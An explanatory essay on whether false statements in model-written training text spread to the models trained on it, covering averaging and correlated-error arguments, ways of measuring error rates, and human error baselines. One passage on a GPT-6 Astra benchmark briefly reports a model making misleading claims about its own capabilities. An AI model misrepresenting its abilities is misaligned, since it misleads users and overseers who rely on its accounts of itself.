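# Do Hallucinations in Training Text Matter? Model Errors, Human Errors and What Training Does with Them

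## The question and the two arguments

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by training on very large collections of text. Until about 2022, people wrote nearly all of that text. Models now write a good part of it, and some of what they write is false. Researchers disagree about how much harm these errors do. One argument is that correct text outweighs scattered errors when the collection is large enough, and that people make plenty of mistakes in writing too. The other is that a model makes the same mistake repeatedly, and a new model trained on enough copies of that mistake will learn it.

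### Learning by prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the open model Trinity Large (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*), a token covers a little under five characters of English on average. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that did come next and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable in that place. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. In a 2024 post, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy likened the task to a closed-book exam in "reciting arbitrary passages of the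 internet given the first few words".

Nobody marks the training passages true or false, so training adjusts the weights by the same procedure whether a sentence has the right date or the wrong one.

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* separates hallucinations that contradict the user's prompt from those that contradict the training data or the outside world. It illustrates the first kind with the question of how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. The paper also proves that pretraining would produce a model that makes errors even if the training text contained none. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a hallucination as the model's real best guess, which it gives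 even though the guess is very unlikely to be right.

### How model-written text gets into a corpus

Developers produce much of this model-written text deliberately because they have run short of web text. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) say in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that filtered collections already cover most of the crawlable web. Training repeatedly on the same text is a poor substitute for new text. NVIDIA researcher Tramel (2026) says in a lecture, *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, that repetition starts to hurt at about four passes for older model designs and about two for the sparser ones that leading developers now use. So developers have one model, the generator, write text to train another, the student.

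The generator can rephrase an existing page or write from memory. In Tramel's example of rephrasing, the original text gives California's electricity generation in 2019 as about 285 TWh, nearly one-fifth of it solar. The rewritten version keeps these facts but changes the wording, with the state's grid producing "roughly 285 terawatt-hours" and solar supplying close to 20 percent. When writing from memory, the generator gets a topic or an instruction and supplies the facts from its own weights. Microsoft's Phi models, the first of which appeared in 2023, trained partly on textbooks that a model had written this way. The two methods can fail in different ways. A rephrasing can garble a fact or repeat a mistake in the source, whereas a textbook written from memory has no source to follow.

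Rephrasing produces the largest volume of synthetic training text. Niklaus and colleagues report that NVIDIA rephrased two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC corpus, and their own open corpus, FinePhrase, adds 486 billion. For Trinity Large, the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens: about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mix of 20 trillion, and generated text made up about two-fifths of that mix if all of it was included. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a pretraining corpus that consists entirely of model-written text and grew out of 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Tramel's lecture concludes that "synthetic pretraining is the way frontier models are built."

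Two details of this practice affect errors. First, the generators are often small, because Niklaus and colleagues found that the student gained no further benefit from a generator with more than about a billion parameters (model weights). A model that size stores facts poorly, which matters less when it copies them from a page than when it has to supply them itself. Second, developers share corpora. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose developers refreshed their English web text mainly from a later version of Nemotron-CC. An error that a generator leaves in a shared corpus can reach every student trained on that corpus.

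Developers pick up the rest without seeking it when they collect pages from the web. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over English-language pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive that many training corpora start from. In the July 2026 crawl, 10 percent of all pages showed signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the figure was 35 percent. That is probably the best single number for new pages, but by the Pew Research Center's own account only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, and dated pages are not a random sample. A separate 2026 study of the Internet Archive also found a figure of 35 percent for newly published websites.

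Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate the AI-generated share of the whole web, including old pages, at about 24 percent in August 2026, rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. This estimate covers all languages, excludes very short pages and corrects for the detectors' mistakes, so it is not directly comparable with Pew's 10 percent. The share is highest on the least connected sites, the small business and personal pages, and much lower on .edu and .gov domains.

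Developers filter the pages they collect, so the share of AI text on the web can differ from the share in a training corpus. In Transformer's 2024 article *Synthetic data is more useful than you think*, the researcher Pablo Villalobos said that existing spam filters should also catch low-quality AI text. They may, but a quality filter scores a page on how it reads, so a fluent page with a wrong date could still pass. Paying people to write doesn't guarantee human text either. Scientific American's *AI-Generated Data Can Poison Future AI Models* reported in 2023 on a small study in which crowd workers wrote 46 summaries of medical abstracts, and about a third showed signs of ChatGPT use.

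### The averaging argument

The case for not worrying runs as follows.

1. False statements are a small minority of the statements in a large corpus.
2. They differ from one another. One text misdates a treaty by a year, another by a decade, a third names the wrong city.
3. So on any given fact the correct statement outnumbers each particular false one.
4. Training fits the model to the proportions in the corpus, and the answer it then gives most readily is the most frequent one.

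It follows that the student settles on the truth even though many of its texts are wrong somewhere. People who argue this way usually add that human text has errors too, and that models learned from it anyway. They have a point about the state of the human web. In another post that Willison quotes, Karpathy wrote that the "average webpage on the internet is so random and terrible" that it is unclear how earlier models learned anything from it.

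Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, makes the argument in Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast interview. He recalls an experiment on handwritten digits in which half the training images had wrong labels. Those labels stayed fixed, so the network never saw the same images with the right labels. Its error rate still fell to 5 percent or less. Large networks, Hinton says, "can do much better than their training data", much as a good student discards the half of an advisor's teaching that is rubbish. The label frequencies help explain the result. If the wrong labels are spread evenly across the nine other digits, half the pictures of a 7 are labeled "7" and less than 6 percent have any particular wrong label, so the right label is nine times as common as any other.

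Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the idea into theorems. They argue that a model that imitates many people implicitly takes a majority vote among them. The vote affects its answers only at a low temperature, a setting at which the model nearly always picks its most probable answer. At the ordinary setting, it reproduces people's errors in proportion to how often they make them and does no better than the best person it imitates. In a test on chess, a model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 played at around 1500, as did one trained on players rated up to 1300. A third, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues connect to a lack of diversity in its games.

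### The counterargument

The opposing case accepts the last premise and attacks the second.

1. A generator's statement about a fact depends on its weights, and these stay the same from one document to the next. Where it is wrong, it tends to be wrong in the same way.
2. One generator can write many millions of documents, and several developers may train on them.
3. So on the facts that the generator has wrong, one particular false statement can match or outnumber the correct one.
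4. Training fits the student to those proportions, whether or not the statement is true.

More text from the same generator then adds more copies of the error without correcting it. Suppose a hundred people write about an obscure treaty and five of them get the year wrong, each in a different way. The right year appears 95 times and each wrong year once. If a thousand model-written pages are then added that all give the same wrong year, that year outnumbers the right one by 1,000 to 95. The same problem would arise with Hinton's digits if every mislabelled 7 were labelled "1". The labels would be split evenly between "7" and "1", so the network would have no majority to learn from.

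People were making versions of this argument early on. "As long as some reasonable fraction is AI-generated, it becomes an issue," the computer scientist Rik Sarkar told Scientific American in 2023, although his own experiments were on image generators. Much of the early alarm came from work on model collapse, the decline that occurs when models train on earlier models' output for several generations. Those experiments didn't separate the effects of false statements from other kinds of damage. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) addresses false statements more directly. In its experiments, small models trained on contradictory mathematics failed to filter out "consistent or learnable false structure", a narrower category than falsehood in general.

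The two sides contradict each other very little. Zhang and colleagues prove their result for a single teacher whose mistakes are uniformly random, and for several teachers who are each reliable on a different subject and guess at random elsewhere. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that a model can outdo error-prone experts by removing their noise, as long as their errors are uncorrelated. Anyone who uses these results to defend a corpus from one generator has to show that the generator's errors meet that condition. The example of counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" suggests that some do not, since ten trials gave only two different answers, both wrong, and at least one of them therefore came up five times or more.

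But the counterargument also has a gap, because its first premise is most plausible when the generator writes from memory. In rephrasing, most of the facts come from the source, and if the generator miscopies an occasional number or name, those errors may well follow no pattern. Human errors are also not necessarily random. People pass on the same myths, and Krestnikov cites earlier work in which language models reproduced falsehoods common among humans.

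### Gwern's case for old output

In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (2025), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern defends training on older models' output without relying on averaging. Gwern describes four ways a new model could benefit from a worse model's text, even if the new model has more data and learns better from it.

Old model output is a historical record, and a new model that has learned to recognize GPT-3's errors can discount them. Old output can also preserve data that isn't available elsewhere. OpenAI says it deleted GPT-3's original training sets, so GPT-3's text may carry traces of books that later models weren't trained on. A post generated from a private database may also be the only public trace of that database.

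The remaining two answers bear more directly on errors. The first is that people add information to model output when they select, edit, vote on or comment on it. Gwern grants that a random GPT-3 sample may be useless, but one that a person picked out of 1,024 carries up to ten bits of information about that person's judgment, since ten bits is what it takes to single out one item among 1,024. A comment that points out a mistake is even more valuable. The second answer is that output can store computation. If a model generates many answers and keeps the best, a student trained on those answers gets the benefit of all that work without repeating it. In Gwern's account, this makes the student robust to the generator's random errors, but systematic errors require a check from outside the model, such as the game tree in chess, which a program can search to find out which move was better.

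On the disputed premise, Gwern is closer to the critics than his title suggests. The value he describes comes largely from what happened to the text after it was generated, or from a source that only the generator could reach. An unread page on an abandoned website has had no such treatment. Selection also adds information only about what the selector looked at. If someone publishes the most readable of ten drafts, that choice doesn't show whether its dates are right. Developers can run code and check a sum, and Transformer reported in 2024 that AI companies do test their synthetic data before using it, especially in mathematics and programming. But the founding year of a small town can't be worked out by searching, as a game tree can, so somebody has to look it up.

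### What a judge of a corpus has to find out

Someone deciding whether to train on a body of model-written text therefore has four things to establish.

- How many errors it contains. The claim error rate is the share of individual factual claims that are false; the document error rate is the share of documents with at least one false claim, and it can be far higher for the same text.
- What to compare that number with. The alternative is usually human-written web text with errors of its own, sometimes the very pages that the generator rephrased.
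- Whether the errors are random, taking a new form each time, or systematic, recurring in a form that a student can learn. The error correlation, written ρ, expresses how much likelier one text is to be wrong about a fact when another text is wrong about it.
- What effect the errors have on the student: which false statements it goes on to make that it would not have made after training on the alternative.

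## Measuring the error rate of model-written text

Measuring the errors in a corpus takes four steps.

1. Draw a random sample of documents. Error rates differ a great deal by subject, so a sample of well-known subjects flatters the corpus.
2. Split each document into single claims. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" makes three (a place, a year and a number of prizes), and any of them could be wrong while the others are right.
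3. Check each claim against a source, such as an encyclopedia, the web or, for a rephrased document, the page it came from.
4. Divide the number of false claims by the number checked, and give a range. If 40 claims out of 2,000 are false, the rate is 2 percent and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.7. The true range is wider if errors bunch together in a few documents.

The method goes back to FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. They had models write short biographies, split these into "atomic facts" and checked each one against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58 percent of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies. The figure fell from about 80 percent for the best-known people to about 16 percent for the most obscure. Some of the unsupported facts may be true but missing from Wikipedia.

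Later versions replaced the encyclopedia with a search engine. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers built SAFE, in which a language model runs Google searches on each claim and decides whether the results support it. AI labs now use similar graders on their own products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is an update to that model's system card, the safety and performance report released with it. It describes a grading model with web access that looks for factual errors in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI reports a claim error rate and a document error rate, counting each response as a document.

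### Claims and documents

A short calculation shows how far the second rate can exceed the first. If each claim has a 2 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, a document with 30 claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45.

With 100 claims the probability is 87 percent. So anyone quoting an error rate has to say which of the two it is.

The two rates can also change by very different amounts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but that its responses contained an error only 3 percent less often. OpenAI attributes the gap to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response, which is enough to account for it. For example, if 2 percent of claims were wrong, 45 percent of 30-claim responses would contain an error. Cutting the claim error rate by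 23 percent would reduce that share to 37 percent, but if the responses also grew to 37 or 38 claims, it would return to 44 percent.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors cluster. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave three AI tools up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok in the United States and asked questions a reporter might ask. They found about 36 hallucinations in 40 answers. If these had been spread at random, they would have affected about 24 answers, but they affected only 12. When errors cluster like this, the 45 percent estimate is too high, and a developer has fewer faulty documents to discard.

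### Three rates under one name

People use "hallucination rate" for at least three quantities:

- the share of wrong answers to hard questions that a model has to answer without sources;
- the share of false claims in ordinary long-form writing;
- the share of claims that a rewrite adds to its source or changes.

The error rate for long-form writing is the closest match for training text that a model writes from memory, and the error rate for rewrites applies to text that it rephrases. Public leaderboards usually show a different rate, measured on hard questions.

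Some published rates measure none of these. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 4.2 percent on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark appears under alignment, and the accompanying text is about the model's misleading claims about its own capabilities, so it probably has little to do with dates and names. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the figure had changed from 4.2 to 2 percent and back within about a day. Two Stanford researchers told her that the system card did not give the number of test items. Without that number, a reader can't tell how much of such a change is noise. With 100 items, a result of 4 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 10 percent, while with 5,000 items the range is about 3.5 to 4.6 percent.

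### Hard questions and abstentions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is the best-known test of hard questions. It tested models without search or other tools on 6,000 questions about law, health, software and other professional subjects. One question required the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer was 24.8; "25" counted as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. The instructions told the models to answer only if confident, and the graders counted an admission of ignorance as an abstention.

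The benchmark's hallucination rate is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partially correct + abstentions).

The rate measures only what a model does when it fails to give the right answer, so a model that knows a lot but always guesses when it doesn't know scores badly.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), launched in October, drops questions that had become too easy. Its lowest hallucination rate is 4 percent, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and its highest accuracy is 68 percent, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table uses these figures to calculate, for four models, the share of given answers that were wrong, leaving out partially correct ones. This share is more useful for judging training text. Scores from v1.1 are not comparable with those from the earlier version.

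| Model (version of the test) | Correct, % of questions | Hallucination rate, % | Wrong, % of questions | Wrong, % of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39 | 81 | 49 | 56 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 26 | 22 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68 | about 69 | about 22 | about 24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | about 59 | 11 | about 5 | about 7 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 were wrong about equally often when they answered. The benchmark's own rate makes Haiku look three times as reliable because Haiku declined to answer most of the questions it couldn't get right. A student model isn't trained on answers that the generator declined to give, so the rate that matters for training text is the share of given answers that were wrong, shown in the last column.

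Other benchmarks count abstentions differently. *KGHaluBench* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions. On that basis, two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, had hallucination rates of 30 and 58.67 percent. Both gave acceptable answers to 38.8 percent of the questions, but Llama abstained more often. Artificial Analysis' formula would give rates of 49 and 96 percent for the same results. Developers can shift these rates without teaching a model anything new. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without sources, and so gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

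A model can decline to answer a question and still make false claims in the same response, and a benchmark that scores only the refusal misses them. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist and reviewed 64 responses in which the model had declined to answer. In 23 of them the model went on to make specific claims about related concepts, and 11 of the 64 contained false information.

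A rate from hard questions overstates the error rate of ordinary prose, mainly because of how the questions are chosen. Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on many leading models and used the results to keep the set difficult. Ordinary documents consist largely of claims too easy for such a test, such as the country a city is in or the century of a war. A writer can also leave out details it doesn't know, whereas a test question may ask for exactly those details. Suppose a document makes 30 claims, of which 27 are easy, with an error rate of 0.5 percent, and 3 are as hard as the benchmark's, with an error rate of 25 percent. The document's overall error rate is about 3 percent.

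The benchmark understates the error rate of model-written text in one respect. Its instructions invite the model to abstain, and a developer who orders a textbook chapter usually doesn't. A model told to write 2,000 words on a minor medieval treaty will probably supply a date whether it knows one or not. The more a developer asks for specifics on obscure subjects, the more the writing task resembles a benchmark of hard questions.

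### Ordinary long-form writing

The clearest absolute figures for everyday use are about a year old. OpenAI's December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 reported that 0.8 percent of claims were incorrect on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. It found a major error in 5.8 percent of responses with web browsing and 10.9 percent without it. The figure without browsing is the better guide to writing from memory.

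Models have improved since then, but the 2026 cards measure the improvement on harder material. OpenAI tested the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 on three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The larger version, Sol, made roughly 60 percent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. The smaller Luna made more than 60 percent fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30 percent fewer on the other two sets. OpenAI warns that rates on these prompts do not reflect how often errors occur in production. The 60 percent reduction also can't be applied to GPT-5.2's 0.8 percent, because the baseline model and the prompts are both different. A claim error rate of around 1 percent or less is a fair guess for the best late-2026 models when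 they write about ordinary subjects and can search.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a measurement that the older cards lack. Besides counting responses with any error, OpenAI checked whether Astra repeated the specific error a user had flagged in an earlier model's answer. Astra repeated such errors significantly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This measurement is interesting for training text because an error that returns in a later model is unlikely to be random.

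All of these numbers come from models other than the ones that write most training text. System cards cover large commercial products, often with search and long reasoning, while the models that write training text are often much smaller. Error rates also depend on the subject, as FActScore showed with biographies. A developer therefore has to sample the actual corpus. Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, which presents a method for generating new documents from existing ones, did this.

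### Fabricated references

References should be counted separately because they are easy to check and models get them wrong more often than most other claims. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, without access to search, for five papers on each of twenty computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but had some detail wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. The error rate is therefore 17 percent if only invented papers count as errors, and 85 percent if any mistake counts.

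The model made fewer mistakes when citing better-known papers. Accuracy began to rise at around 90 citations, and beyond about 1,200 the model reproduced references almost word for word. It recalled titles and first authors at the lowest citation counts, journals and page numbers only for much better-known papers, and years of publication hardly at all. In an example from marketing, the model combined the names of real authors, part of a real title and a real journal into a reference to a nonexistent article. FActScore found the same pattern using fame instead of citation counts. When the training text rarely mentions something, the model fills the gaps with plausible details.

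Search reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents, mostly from 2025. It classed an address as hallucinated if the link was dead and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine held no copy from any date. Depending on the system, 3 to 13 percent of the addresses had probably never existed, though some may have been obscure pages that the archive never visited. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent, which cited 113 addresses per query, had the highest rate, at 13.3 percent. Because that estimate is based on 11,309 addresses, its interval is narrow, from 12.7 to 13.9 percent. The estimate for GPT-4.1, 5.4 percent, is based on only 336 addresses and has a wider interval, from 3.0 to 7.7 percent.

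Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool that tests whether web addresses work, and let them correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell below 1 percent for all three. A developer can run the same kind of check over a whole corpus with little effort, though a working link doesn't prove that the page supports the claim.

### Rewrites and their sources

A rephrased document needs to be checked against its source, to find what the generator changed, and against the facts, to find how much of it is false, including any errors already in the source. If 3 percent of the claims on a web page are false and the generator makes another 1 percent false, about 4 percent of the claims in the rewrite are false. Rephrasing added only the 1 percent, since the other 3 percent would have gone into the training text anyway.

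The study by Hagar and colleagues gives an idea of what the generator's share might be, although its tools answered questions about documents and did not rewrite them. Thirty percent of the answers contained at least one hallucination. With only 40 answers, the uncertainty range is roughly 18 to 45 percent, and a single annotator judged them all. The rate was 13 percent for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the documents, and 40 percent for both ChatGPT and Gemini. These rates are probably too high for rephrased text, because rephrasing one page is easier than combining dozens.

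The kinds of error are more informative than the rate. The tools seldom invented names or numbers. They added descriptions that the documents didn't support, such as that an article was "written for a general audience", and they presented opinions as facts. For example, they turned a senator's view at a hearing into a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. In a pretraining corpus, the same kind of error would turn the true sentence "the manufacturer says the supplement prevents colds" into the false sentence "the supplement prevents colds". An automatic comparison of names, dates and quantities would miss this error because none of them changed.

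### The judge's own mistakes

People can check a few thousand claims by hand, but checking a corpus of billions of documents requires an automatic judge, usually another language model. Such judges agree with people more closely on a model's overall score than on individual claims. Min and colleagues reported that their automatic version of FActScore came within 2 percentage points of the human result, but in an overall score, a true claim marked false can cancel out a false claim marked true. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72 percent of about 16,000 individual claims. Its developers examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76 of them. At that rate, SAFE would be wrong on nearly 7 percent of all claims, even if it was right wherever it agreed with the annotators.

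An error of that size does little harm when 42 percent of the claims are unsupported, as in ChatGPT's biographies of 2023. It can swamp a rate of 1 percent. Let p be the true claim error rate, s the share of false claims that the judge catches and f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

m = p·s + (1 − p)·f.

A fairly good judge might have s = 80 percent and f = 2 percent. If 1 percent of the claims are false, the judge reports 2.8 percent. Out of 10,000 claims it flags 278, and 198 of those are true. If 40 percent of the claims are false, the same judge reports 33 percent. It overstates low rates and understates high ones, so a corpus with few errors and one with many look more alike than they are.

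Solving the equation for the true rate gives p = (m − f) ÷ (s − f), but the formula is only useful if f is known precisely. With a measured rate of 2.8 percent, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent implies that about 2.3 percent of the claims are false, and a false-alarm rate of 3 percent implies that none are. Repeating the test doesn't solve this problem, because a judge can make the same mistakes each time. Jackson and colleagues ran their benchmark ten times on a sample of models and got almost identical scores, which shows that the procedure is stable but not that it is accurate. Their evidence on accuracy comes from comparing four grading models with human graders, and they chose the one that agreed with the humans best.

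A judge can also underestimate the error rate. If it never flags a true claim but misses a fifth of the false ones, an actual error rate of 1 percent will appear as 0.8 percent. Misses are most likely when the judge and the generator learned the same falsehood and the judge has no outside source to correct it. Developers most need to find these errors because they are the ones likely to recur.

The practical remedy is to have people recheck part of the judge's work. In the example above, they could check all 278 flagged claims and throw out the 198 false alarms. The other 9,722 claims would still include about 20 false ones, or one in every 500, so a spot check of a hundred would usually find none. Reviewers would need to check several thousand to estimate the misses with any accuracy, unless they concentrated on the obscure names, dates and references that generators most often get wrong.

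## Human error rates and what the comparison shows

A claim error rate of 1 or 2 percent is less alarming when compared with human web text, the usual alternative, which also contains errors. Researchers have counted mistakes in human writing since at least the 1930s and have found rates from about 3 percent to more than 60 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted, so a rate is of little use as a baseline without its unit.

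### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Developers train models on Wikipedia, and researchers check models against it. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, looked for contradictions within the English edition. The Stanford team drew 700 single facts at random from the edition of November 1, 2024. For each fact, CLAIRE, a program that combines a language model with a search engine, searched the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting passages. It flagged 44 facts, and human reviewers confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3 percent of the sample, with a 99 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 5.0 percent.

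A typical case concerns the Brazilian architect Lúcio Costa. The article on his colleague Oscar Niemeyer gave Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gave his birth date as February 1902, which would make him 34. The team assembled a larger collection of 331 contradictions. More than half involved numbers, and in 23 percent of the collection the two numbers differed by one unit, often a year.

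The team treats 3.3 percent as a minimum because CLAIRE can miss contradictions. On a test set of 478 facts, its AUROC was 75.1 percent, which means it rates a contradicted fact as more suspicious than a consistent one about three times out of four, compared with half the time for guessing. The test facts had already passed through a filter that kept suspicious-looking ones, so they are harder to judge than a random sample, and the score can't be used directly to correct the 3.3 percent. For example, if CLAIRE caught 70 percent of the contradictions in the random sample, the true share would be 4.7 percent. CLAIRE also raises many false alarms, sometimes mistaking rounding, translated titles or two people with the same name for a conflict. Without the human reviewers, the result would have been 6.3 percent.

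The 3.3 percent figure is a minimum for contradictions, so Wikipedia's claim error rate could be lower or higher. It could be lower because, when two articles give different dates, the sampled fact may be the correct one. If contradictions came in simple pairs, with one side right and the other wrong, this evidence would imply that only about 1.6 percent of Wikipedia's facts are false. In about a tenth of the collected cases, the conflict came from different definitions of a term, so both statements may be defensible. The error rate could be higher because comparing articles does not reveal a false statement about something that no other article mentions.

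### Errors per encyclopedia article

In 2005 the journal Nature compared Wikipedia with the Encyclopaedia Britannica. It sent experts pairs of articles on scientific subjects without telling them which encyclopedia each article came from, and received 42 usable reviews. The experts listed 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia, or about four per article, and 123 in Britannica, or about three per article. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia.

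Britannica published a long rebuttal the following year. It objected, among other things, that Nature had sent some reviewers only excerpts, so they reported material as missing that was in the full article. Nature stood by its report. For judging training text, the dispute matters less than the decision to count omissions at all, because an omission can spoil an encyclopedia article but doesn't put a false statement into a corpus. Converting Nature's count into an error rate per claim would also require the number of claims in each article. Four errors would be 4 percent of 100 claims and 1 percent of 400.

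### Misquotation in medical journals

The largest body of evidence concerns references in medical papers. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations. In this literature, a quotation is any statement with a reference attached, and it is wrong if the cited source doesn't support it. In most of the studies, two people independently checked the statements against the sources.

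On average, 16.9 percent of the quotations were wrong (95 percent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0), and 8.0 percent were seriously wrong. In one serious case, authors described memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. In a minor case, 42 abscesses in 40 patients became 42 patients. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, and the error rate did not improve over that time. Error rates varied widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that the rate in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 46 percent.

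Some of that disagreement comes from how the error rate is calculated. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, found that most studies divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references checked. This inflates the rate because authors often quote the same reference more than once, about 1.66 times on average in the studies that recorded this. An earlier meta-analysis by Jergas and Baethge put the error rate at 25.4 percent, but it fell to 17.0 percent when they recalculated the same 28 studies per quotation. Mogull's own estimate, which excludes second-hand citations where the data allowed, is 14.5 percent.

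A misquotation can still be a true statement attributed to the wrong paper, and an accurate quotation can repeat a false result. Minor quotation errors can also be plainly false statements. Mogull's example is a paper that reported no link between blood retinol and later cancer, citing a study that had looked only at breast cancer.

### Newspapers

Scott Maier, a journalism researcher, surveyed about 4,800 people whom 14 American newspapers had cited as sources and published the results in 2005. The sources found errors in 61 percent of the stories. This is a document error rate, and it includes matters of judgment such as a misleading emphasis. If each story makes 30 claims, it corresponds to a claim error rate of about 3 percent if errors are independent, and a higher rate if they cluster.

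Published corrections show in more detail what kinds of mistakes people make. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classifies 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023. The largest group, 57 corrections, involved wrong names, such as those of people, places or organizations. Wrong values accounted for 29 and wrong dates for 24. In 23 cases, the writer had typed a word by its sound and picked the wrong Japanese characters. Fifteen involved the wrong number of digits, such as "two tons" for 20,000 tons, and 11 involved the wrong unit or period, such as a price per barrel that should have been per gallon.

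These counts do not give an error rate, because newspapers correct only mistakes that someone notices and reports. In a later study, Maier found that American papers corrected fewer than 2 percent of the stories in which sources had identified factual errors.

### The "2 to 3 percent" figure for web text

None of these studies covers the ordinary web pages that make up most of a pretraining corpus. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) does give a figure for them, stating that "common web scrapes contain 2-3% demonstrably false factual claims". It attributes this to "studies" but names none that checked a sample of web pages. The sentence cites only *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of other people's research on hallucination, so the original measurement, if anyone made it, would be in earlier work.

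Mohsin and colleagues then put the figure into a formula in which the share of false training examples sets a minimum for a model's error rate. Hinton's experiment with mislabelled digits is a counterexample, because the network ended up far more accurate than its labels. The true rate for web text may well be close to 2 or 3 percent. But we don't know what text, if any, was sampled, who checked it or what counted as an error, so developers shouldn't use the figure as a baseline.

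### Comparing the figures

| Source | Result | Unit | Checker | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semnani and colleagues, on Wikipedia | at least 3.3% | single fact | CLAIRE, then people | another passage in Wikipedia contradicts the fact |
| Nature (2005), on Wikipedia and Britannica | about 4 and 3 | errors per article | subject experts | a false or misleading statement, or an omission |
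| Baethge and Jergas, on medical papers | 16.9%, of which 8.0 points serious | statement with a reference | researchers who read the cited source | the source doesn't support the statement |
| Mogull, on medical papers | 14.5% | statement with a reference | researchers who read the cited source | the same, mostly without second-hand citations |
| Maier (2005), on newspapers | 61% | story | people cited in the story | anything they considered wrong, including emphasis |
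| Iwamoto and colleagues, on a newspaper | no rate | published correction | the newspaper | a mistake that the newspaper acknowledged |
| Mohsin and colleagues, on web text | 2–3% | claim | none named | "demonstrably false", not defined |

A sentence can be a contradiction, a misquotation or a false claim without being either of the others. For example, "The bridge opened in 1931", with a reference to a local history, could be any one of the three alone.

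- If the bridge opened in 1932 and the history gives 1931, the quotation is accurate and the claim is false.
- If the bridge did open in 1931 but the history never mentions it, the claim is true and the quotation is wrong.
- If the bridge opened in 1931 and another article gives 1932, there is a contradiction, although this sentence has nothing wrong with it.

The accuracy of the year matters most for a model learning about the bridge, and none of the percentages in the table measures exactly that.

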